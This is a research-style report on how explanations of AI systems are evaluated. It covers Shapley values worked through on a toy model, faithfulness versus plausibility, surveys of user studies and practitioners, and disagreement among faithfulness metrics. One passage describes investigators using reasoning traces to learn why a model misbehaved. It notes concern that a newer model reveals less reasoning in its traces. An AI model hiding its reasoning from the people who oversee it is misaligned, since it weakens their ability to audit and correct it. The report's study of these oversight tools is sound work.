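# Evaluating explanations of AI systems: faithfulness benchmarks and practical use

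## What explanations of AI systems are and how they are judged

An explanation of an AI system is any output offered as an account of why a model behaved as it did. The model may be a credit scorer, an image classifier or a large language model, and the explanation may be a column of numbers, highlighted words, or text ranging from a sentence to several pages. Researchers call the study of these explanations explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. Much of the demand for explanations exists because neural networks compute their outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why one applicant got a loan and the next did not.

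Some models don't need explanations, either because their mistakes have only minor consequences or because long use has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of software that sorts mail by postal code. They trace the need for explanation to what they call incompleteness, meaning that nobody has managed to write down everything the model should satisfy. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to define fairness in code, and an engineer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A person who can see the grounds for a decision can check them against requirements that were never formalized.

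### Kinds of explanation and their readers

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a doctor whose software predicts flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" support the prediction, "no fatigue" counts against it, and the doctor can compare these attributions with her own medical knowledge before acting. Developers also use attributions to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts not used in training. The attributions put much of the weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so part of the classifier's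 accuracy came from a quirk of the archive.

A rationale marks a subset of the input as important, without scores. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a system that picks out short, coherent pieces of a text that are enough to produce the same prediction as the full text. These excerpts suit a reader who has to check many predictions about long documents and doesn't have time to reread every document.

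For someone whom a bank has turned down, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the counterfactual explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It states how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to come out differently. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. Such statements should help people understand a decision, contest it, or do better next time, and a lender can supply them without disclosing how its model works. Wachter and colleagues add that the smallest change that would change the decision is not always the most helpful one to report, because it may involve something the person cannot control, such as her age.

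For large language models, researchers also extract features from the model's internals. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by the inputs that switch it on, such as text in a particular language. In their review of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues treat each label as a hypothesis that needs testing on new examples, including near misses. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes a method that produces readable text directly from activations.

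Language models also produce reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which many researchers call its chain of thought. Developers use traces and internal features to fix a model, while auditors and incident investigators use them to establish why a model did something it should not have done. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes such investigations at Anthropic. Lindsey also worries that traces from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 give investigators less to read, because the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

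### A toy model and its Shapley values

The differences between these kinds of explanation are easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. The model takes three features, A, B and C, each present or absent. Its score is 0.1 for an empty input, and rises by 0.6 if at least one of A and B is present and by 0.2 if C is present. With all three present, the score is 0.9, and a feature attribution has to divide the 0.8 increase among them.

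Shapley values are a standard way to divide a model's score among its input features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns together. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

| Order of adding | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
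| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The whole 0.6 goes to whichever of A and B comes first, and each comes first in half of the orders. So A and B get 0.3 each, C gets 0.2, and the three values sum to 0.8.

Real models have many more features, and there is often no obvious way to make one absent. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), approximates Shapley values by treating an absent feature as unknown and averaging the model's output over the values it might have had. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input with parts removed, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The closer a copy is to the original,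 the more heavily it counts in the fit.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among attributions that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the contributions add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The theorem does not address whether the doctor or the loan applicant needs this kind of explanation.

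In the toy model, a rationale for the score of 0.9 could be either A with C or B with C, since either pair is enough. If a firm acts on every score above 0.5, the smallest counterfactual is removing both A and B, which lowers the score to 0.3. Removing A alone leaves the score at 0.9. Feature A therefore has an attribution of 0.3, appears in one of two equally good rationales, and makes no difference by itself. All three statements are correct, but a person who saw only one of them would get a quite different idea of how much A matters depending on which one it was.

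### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the behaviour of the model it explains. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how well it matches what experts would say. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many papers conflated the two or didn't make clear which one they had measured, and urged researchers to keep them separate. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's "true reasoning process", which is harder to determine than its behaviour. A third property, usefulness, is how much an explanation improves its user's performance on a stated task.

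An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations to explain another model's predictions will produce reasons that people like, regardless of what happened inside that model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's actual grounds. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it carries legal consequences. It also would not help her catch a bad prediction.

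A printout of every parameter in a neural network is perfectly faithful, because it is the model itself, but it would neither persuade nor help a loan applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a completely faithful explanation would usually have to describe the whole model, so they settle for one that is faithful to the model's behaviour near a single input.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as a hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system colours the words of a text by their supposed importance, but it actually picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find coloured words more convincing than coloured punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right, and their results improve. Yet the colours have no connection with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude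 that users' performance cannot be used to measure faithfulness.

The example is contrived, since a system that could detect the model's errors might as well report them directly. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a real result with the same structure, from 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues. Editing a particular direction in a model's activations changed the model's answer, as it would if the model normally used that direction, but the edit worked through a previously dormant pathway. The direction could therefore be used to steer the model, but not to explain how it normally reached its answers.

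Plausibility is the easiest of the three properties to measure when human annotations exist. Researchers ask people to mark the relevant part of an image or text, then compute how much the explanation overlaps with it. *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues against making this overlap a goal, because people assume that a sensible explanation goes with a sensible decision. A method that maximises overlap will also give sensible-looking explanations for the model's mistakes, so users can no longer spot a mistake by its implausible explanation.

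Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. They cite the SHAP paper as one of several that blur the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility to humans. Lundberg and Lee had supported their method partly by showing that its values matched how crowd workers divided credit in small puzzles. In one puzzle, a "sickness score" was 5 with either fever or cough alone and 2 with both. The criticism is a little harsh, since the workers knew the rule and therefore understood the model they were judging. But agreement on such a simple rule is weak support for the method's explanations of networks that nobody understands.

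An implausible explanation is sometimes valuable because it can expose a flaw in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken machine-learning courses. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Part of this shift may have come from seeing the same pictures a second time, since there was no comparison group that did so without explanations.

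Those students were also right to blame the model, because the experimenters had rigged it. Outside an experiment, a viewer can't be sure the model is at fault. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that a strange heat map may come from a flawed model or from a flawed explanation of a sound one, and that people cannot reliably tell which. This is a good reason to want faithfulness, even for someone who cares only about results. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say faithfulness is necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can still be too coarse to offer any insight.

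### Three levels of evaluation and their costs

How people test an explanation for these properties depends largely on money and time. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the tests into three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its real users on their real task. If the explanation is for doctors, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the experimenter scores the diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations from other people help with the same task. The evaluation requires trained experts' time and a carefully designed experiment, and the result may hold only for that application. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, gives these difficulties as the reason researchers in that area rarely attempt it.

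Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. The participants need not be experts, so they are cheaper and easier to find. They may choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output (forward simulation), or work out what change to the input would change the output. Such experiments can be quick. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to strike out words that the newsgroup classifier ought to ignore, and three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each produced a classifier that did much better on new web pages.

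The simplification also has a drawback, because the result depends on which question the experimenter picks. Suppose a participant knows that the toy model starts at 0.1 and that A, B and C have Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If asked for the score without A, she will probably subtract A's value and answer 0.6, but the model gives 0.9. The Shapley values are correct but mislead her, whereas a participant given the counterfactual would at least know that removing A alone doesn't change the decision.

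In functionally grounded evaluation, a program scores explanations against a formal criterion, so researchers need neither human participants nor approval from an ethics board. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, trained simple models that used at most ten features for any input, so that they knew which features mattered, and found that LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Such a score is a proxy metric, which is easy to compute and stands in for a property that is hard to measure. Most faithfulness metrics are functionally grounded, including those that delete the supposedly important features and record how much the output changes.

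Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of explanation in question, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. To learn which proxies suit which uses, they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would hold a method's measured performance on a task, and patterns across the cells would show which properties of an explanation matter for which kinds of work. They conceded that filling the table would take a lot of resources, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. A researcher with a new method and a deadline usually has time only for the proxy evaluation. The question is then whether a good proxy score predicts anything about how the method performs in a real application.

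## What researchers test and what practitioners do

Several groups have counted how often researchers who propose an explanation method test it on people. Their figures range from one paper in five to fewer than one in a hundred, and much of that range comes from how they counted. Surveys and interviews with people who use explanations are smaller and less precise, but users repeatedly complain that they don't know how to tell whether an explanation is any good.

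### User studies in research papers

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences over seven years. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that look sensible, and one in five evaluated the method with users. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) cites two older reviews. Adadi and colleagues found empirical evaluations in 5% of papers. Anjomshoae and colleagues found thorough evaluations in 9%, informal user studies in 59% and no evaluation in 32%.

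Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of two recent years of papers from each of three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "interpretable". They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The questions covered only what a paper claimed, because the researchers did not want Gemini to judge whether the claims were sound.

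| What the paper claims to contain | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new explanation method | 77% |
| A concrete downstream impact, such as debugging a model | 76% |
| A faithfulness test | 56% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A user study | 11% |
| A formal definition of explainability | 11% |
| A simulated user study | 4% |

The 76% and 11% figures can both be correct, because a researcher can show a concrete impact without recruiting participants. For example, she might use her own method to find a misleading feature, then remove it and get a more accurate model. That wouldn't show that another engineer would have found the feature.

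To check the labels, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with the language model on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. A 12% error rate would hardly change the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it is as large as the entire share of papers labeled as having user studies. That share is probably more reliable than that error rate suggests, because whether a paper has a user study is one of the easier questions on the list, and the share stayed between 9% and 11% in all six conference years. When the researchers repeated the exercise on smaller samples from 2025, the share was 19% at CVPR (computer vision) and 20% at ACL (language processing).

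Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arrived at a much lower number. With a professional librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research literature, for phrases such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", and found 18,254 papers and preprints. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also had a phrase suggesting human involvement, such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic and found no human study in 109. The remaining 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included a human study.

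The 0.7% and the 11% do not conflict, because they are shares of different sets of papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked every paper in a set from three selective conferences for a user study. Suh and colleagues covered journals, conferences and preprints of every kind, read 253 papers, and counted the other 18,001 as having no human study. Their second search looked for "human" or "user" followed by a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but surprisingly not "study". It would therefore have missed a paper whose abstract announced a "user study", unless the abstract also used one of the other phrases. It would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

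A rough calculation suggests that the search missed many user studies. Eleven percent of 617 papers is between 65 and 70, and one in five of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed is at least 60. Together, those two sets of conference papers contain about as many user studies as Suh and colleagues found in a decade of the entire literature. The comparison isn't exact, because the first search would also have missed some of the conference papers, which therefore wouldn't belong in the 18,254. Still, 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues allow for a large error, and point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%.

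Of the 128 human studies they read, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many relied on college students although the explanations were meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some that did recruit experts had only two or three. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with a clearly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* adds that researchers commonly recruit stand-ins for the intended users from online panels, and that only 7% of the evaluation studies it covers set out to examine a particular application. So even the higher counts are a poor measure of how often researchers test an explanation with its real users on their real task. Most of these experiments are human-grounded at best, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms.

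### How practitioners check explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations that used explanations or hoped to. Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation in use, and Shapley values were the most common kind of attribution. The explanations were read mostly by engineers debugging models they had built, before release. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by a model's decisions. The interviewees worried that explanations would reflect accidental correlations in the data, that some took too long to compute, and that others could reveal private information.

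Many of these organisations tested explanations for plausibility, as defined in this report. They treated domain experts' judgement as the ground truth and counted an explanation as successful when it came close to what an expert would have said.

Bhatt and colleagues also list eight deployments and the criterion each organisation used to compare explanations. The three that served loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators used completeness, which requires the features' contributions to add up to the model's output. Exact Shapley values always meet this requirement, even when they mislead the reader, as they can in the toy model. One deployment, a smile detector, used faithfulness. None of the organisations used a criterion that measured whether the reader made better decisions.

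Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods about a recent project. Most (70.6%) had used feature attribution, though they named 16 different techniques for it. The researchers also asked how participants had checked that the explanations were correct, and allowed more than one answer.

| How respondents checked the explanations | Share |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
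| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, and were unsure | 8.8% |

The two groups that did not check make up 23.5% of the respondents. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. The most common reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) and that it was popular (47.1%), while 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Yet 76.5% said the method had helped them at least moderately.

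The survey had only 34 respondents, so each accounts for about three percentage points. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. For readers interested in industry, a larger problem is that 24 respondents worked in academia and only six in industry. The share of respondents who ran user studies is close to the share of papers that contain one, but the two figures are hardly independent because so many respondents belong to the community that writes the papers.

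For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people about explaining models that process text. Industry is better represented in this group, with about ten people working in industry and the rest in universities. Eleven of the 15 (73%) said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. This is compatible with the 76.5% who had found explanations helpful, because the questions were different and a method can help someone but still fall short of what they need.

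The same interviewees were clear that a useful explanation should be simple enough for its reader to understand and should be faithful, "so that it actually reflects what the model does", as one put it. They had much more trouble saying how to check for these qualities. Some complained that nobody agrees on the metrics, others that there are no benchmarks for comparing methods, and that human-written explanations to compare against are scarce and expensive. One remedy they suggested was to add human explanations to more datasets and treat them as the ground truth. But comparing an explanation with a human one measures how plausible it is rather than how faithful it is to the model.

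Many organisations now use another model to check explanations written by language models. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) reports interviews with nine researchers and practitioners, five of them research scientists at large technology companies. The industry participants said they almost always default to automated judges for open-ended text, usually language models that score text against set criteria. They need results quickly and can rarely wait for human annotation. The academics were more willing to collect human annotations, and one professor described annotating a small subset by hand to compare with the automated scores for the rest.

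The participants did not find these scores easy to use. One said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score", and another trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement, which is again a test of plausibility. The quality participants mentioned most often was factualness, which is useful to check but differs from faithfulness. A model's explanation may describe a photograph correctly even if the model reached its answer for other reasons. Three of the nine had never had to evaluate explanations directly and drew on experience with tasks such as translation and summarisation, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies evaluate generated text in general than of how they evaluate explanations.

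Some organisations manage without explanation methods. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff who work on article recommendations at nine news organisations, including the BBC and the *LA Times*. None of the nine explicitly reported using an explainability algorithm for any purpose, although one interviewee from a product team guessed that the engineers there "probably use everything". When something goes wrong, engineers pick a few users and look through their recommendations by hand. The interviewees who were open to offering readers explanations had mostly put it off because other projects or problems with data systems came first. One engineer doubted that readers wanted explanations, since only one person, a student, had got in touch in the recommender's first year.

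Three of the organisations had built dashboards for their newsrooms. An interviewee at one of them said that these displays of recommendations helped editors spot inappropriate pairings. The interviewee recalled a recommender linking a report of arson attacks at a synagogue with an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, a pairing that the editors thought might be inappropriate. Such a display can reveal little about how the model computes its output, but its purpose is clear and people can tell whether it works.

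### Data scientists and misleading explanations

Many people check explanations against their own knowledge or an expert's, so how well these checks work depends on how critically people look. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied this by watching 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. There were six common problems to find, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. For instance, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as might happen if someone filled in missing ages with the average, and this made the model's predictions jump at that age.

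Some participants used SHAP, and the others used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Plotting a curve shows what that feature contributes. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular, which was also a leading reason for choosing a method in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

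Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. About half saw explanations in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. Compared with those who saw the real explanations, these participants had less confidence in the model, as they should. But they did not rate the explanations as significantly less reasonable, or the model as significantly less ready for deployment. Some rationalized the scrambled charts, though experienced data scientists did this less. Users of the additive model read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs.

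Experience can also lead people to underuse a tool. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model of who survived the *Titanic*. The novices treated SHAP's charts as the truth about the model and the data. The experts checked the charts against their own analysis and often ignored them. Several experts noticed signs of bias in the model's output and blamed SHAP, although the bias came from the data or the model. Only two recognised that the charts had helped to expose a real problem.

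The novices answered more of the final questions correctly than the experts (81% against 74%). The difference may be due to chance because the groups were so small, but Naqvi and colleagues think the novices benefited from reading the charts more thoroughly. None of the experts was over 30, and the *Titanic* data is a familiar exercise with nothing at stake, so professionals working on their own models might behave differently. Still, both studies suggest that a data scientist's approval of an explanation is weak evidence in its favor, and that her rejection may also be weak evidence against it.

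### Why few explanations are tested in use

Researchers usually blame the lack of testing on limited resources. Kaur and colleagues explain that a good user study needs people who understand both the mathematics of the models and research on how people use computers, as well as a realistic task that takes no more than about an hour. The industry scientists whom Hossain and colleagues interviewed could seldom wait even for human annotations. Limited resources must be part of the reason, but they do not explain why only 11% of papers contain a formal definition, which requires no participants, or why almost a quarter of the survey respondents had not tested faithfulness, which a program can do. User studies also appear nearly twice as often at CVPR or ACL, although they take just as many resources for researchers who publish there.

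The difference between conferences suggests that publication incentives matter. Researchers who want to publish at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR can see that 77% of accepted explanation papers offer a new method and 89% have no user study. Suh and colleagues want reviewers to challenge papers that claim explainability without evidence, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want them to give more credit for defining problems and designing evaluations. The evidence about incentives is circumstantial, because none of these surveys compared accepted papers with rejected ones, and CVPR and ACL may attract researchers with more applied interests. Publication incentives also have little effect on engineers at a bank or a newspaper, whose jobs don't depend on publishing research.

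Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that the scores matter for their work, and they propose validating each metric against performance on a specific task. Their survey doesn't establish this explanation, because respondents could report that they had not known how to check quality but had no option for saying they found the metrics irrelevant. About a third of respondents had used a metric.

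The interviews give the idea somewhat more support. Engineers who can't make sense of a score have little reason to act on it, and a loan officer gains nothing from learning that an explanation is complete. Determining whether practitioners would be right to ignore the metrics requires experiments that compare scores with how much the explanations help users.

Practitioners may skip the metrics as much for lack of time as because they doubt them. One of the news organisations had a data science team of four, with no specialists, and its priority was to keep improving the product. Teams like that will tend to choose whatever is quick to install, and would probably skip even a good metric if it took a week to set up and interpret.

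The practitioners and academics whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed both named faithfulness as a main requirement, and most of them were dissatisfied with the methods they had, so indifference to faithfulness does not seem to be the cause. Researchers claim to test faithfulness about five times as often as they claim to run user studies. But an engineer who wants to use one of their tests has to choose among many, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the same explanation method can pass some of them and fail others.

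## How faithfulness tests work and why they disagree

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use computational metrics for scoring explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. For a neural network there is usually no correct explanation to compare with, so most faithfulness metrics change the input, run the model again, and compare the new output with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. Different metrics make different changes, and this alone can cause them to rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

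### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common metrics for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input x, and R for the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

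If the rationale contains what the model relied on, removing it should lower the probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. If the rationale is enough for the prediction, the model should do nearly as well with the rationale alone, so a low sufficiency score is good, despite the name. To score a feature attribution, DeYoung and colleagues turn it into a rationale by keeping only the words with the highest values. They either keep as many words as people typically marked in that dataset, or average the results from keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

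The toy model shows how the two metrics can give different results. Its score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if A, B or both are present, and rises by 0.2 if C is present.

| Rationale | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
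| A and C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Among the one-feature rationales, A scores best on sufficiency and C scores best on comprehensiveness. Among the two-feature rationales, A and C together score best on sufficiency, while A and B together score best on comprehensiveness. Both sets of results are correct. Feature A alone brings the model's output most of the way to 0.9, but removing A changes nothing because B takes its place.

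Similar reversals appear in DeYoung and colleagues' results for real models. The table gives their figures for movie reviews and for e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. "Attention" means the weights the model computes when it combines words, and "gradient" means how steeply the output changes when a word's numerical representation changes slightly.

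| Method | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | Pairs: comprehensiveness | Pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On movie reviews, gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. On sentence pairs, attention does slightly better than random scores on one metric and clearly worse on the other.

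LIME comes first in all four columns and may well deserve to, but these two metrics can't establish that on their own. LIME, like both metrics, works by removing parts of the input and watching the output. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, warn that some metrics resemble an explanation method so closely that they mostly measure the resemblance. DeYoung and colleagues were modest about the two metrics, calling their leaderboard a "results board" and declining to favour any one metric.

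### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests for images that use the whole ranking of pixels. The deletion test removes pixels a few at a time, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good explanation makes the curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under it is better. The insertion test starts from an image with no detail and adds pixels in the same order. Here the curve should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

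Suppose one explanation of the toy model ranks the features A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. With so few steps, we can use the average score along the curve instead of the area under it.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.60 |
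| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 |

The feature ranking A, B, C does best on the deletion test because removing both A and B lowers the model's score fastest. Raising the score requires only one of those two features, so C should be added right after A, and the ranking A, C, B does best on the insertion test.

With real images, the shape of the heat map also affects the score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that maps sharply focused on a small region do better on deletion, while maps that spread importance more widely do better on insertion. This explains why the RISE method does well on insertion and why the paper's own method leads on deletion. The paper recommends deletion because it starts from a real image, while insertion starts from a blank one. That argument is reasonable, but deletion also ends with a blank image, and the paper is recommending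 the test on which its own method does best.

Both tests also need something to fill in for missing pixels, which researchers call a baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues considered plain grey, black and blurring, found drawbacks in each, and chose a different one for each test. They started the insertion test from a blurred image, because the first pixels added to a plain canvas can form a misleading shape, such as an oval that the model might classify as a balloon. For deletion, they filled the gaps with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

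Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that nobody has shown that any baseline is truly uninformative. In one of the RISE examples, the model mistakes a black sheep in a photograph of sheep for a cow. If removing a pixel means painting it black, removing the black sheep hardly changes the picture, so an explanation that correctly identifies the sheep as the cause of the error may get a poor score.

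### Infidelity

An attribution contains more information than a ranking, because its numbers can serve as predictions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this into a metric. Let φ be the attribution and I a change to the input, with one number for each feature. Then

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The tester subtracts I from the input and records how far the output falls. She then multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results to get the predicted fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better. In the toy model, removing a feature counts as a change of 1, so the predicted fall is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

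The next table compares two attributions for A, B and C. The Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Occlusion, which measures how far the score falls when each feature is removed by itself, gives (0, 0, 0.2).

| Removed | Actual fall | Shapley prediction | Squared error | Occlusion prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
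| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the tester removes one feature at a time, the Shapley values have a mean error of 0.06 and occlusion has none. If she removes two at a time, the Shapley values still have a mean error of 0.06, but occlusion has 0.12. Over all six removals, both methods have a mean error of 0.06. If she adds a seventh test that removes everything, the Shapley values have the lower mean error, because they sum to the full 0.8.

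Yeh and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When the changes remove one feature at a time, occlusion has the lowest possible infidelity. When they alter single features very slightly, the gradient does. Shapley values are best under a particular weighting of larger removals, which in the toy model amounts to requiring the attributions to add up to the correct total. As Yeh and colleagues say, these results unify many explanation methods in one framework, but they also mean that someone who prefers a particular method can look for changes that favor it.

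Infidelity rests on the assumption that effects add up, and in the toy model they don't. A and B must each have an attribution of 0 to predict the single removals correctly, but their attributions must sum to 0.6 to predict the removal of both. No attribution can meet both conditions. Over the six removals in the table, the one with the lowest infidelity is (0.18, 0.18, 0.08), with a mean error of 0.024, less than half that of either attribution above. C is the only feature with a constant effect, adding 0.2 to the score whatever else is present, yet this attribution gives it only 0.08. This matters in practice because Yeh and colleagues also design new explanations by searching for the attribution that minimises infidelity. They acknowledge that the metric may not capture everything people want from an explanation.

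The reversals can also occur without such a neat overlap between A and B. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a four-feature model and tested three attributions for it on infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Each attribution ranked first on a different metric. In that model, as in this one, adding a feature never lowers the score.

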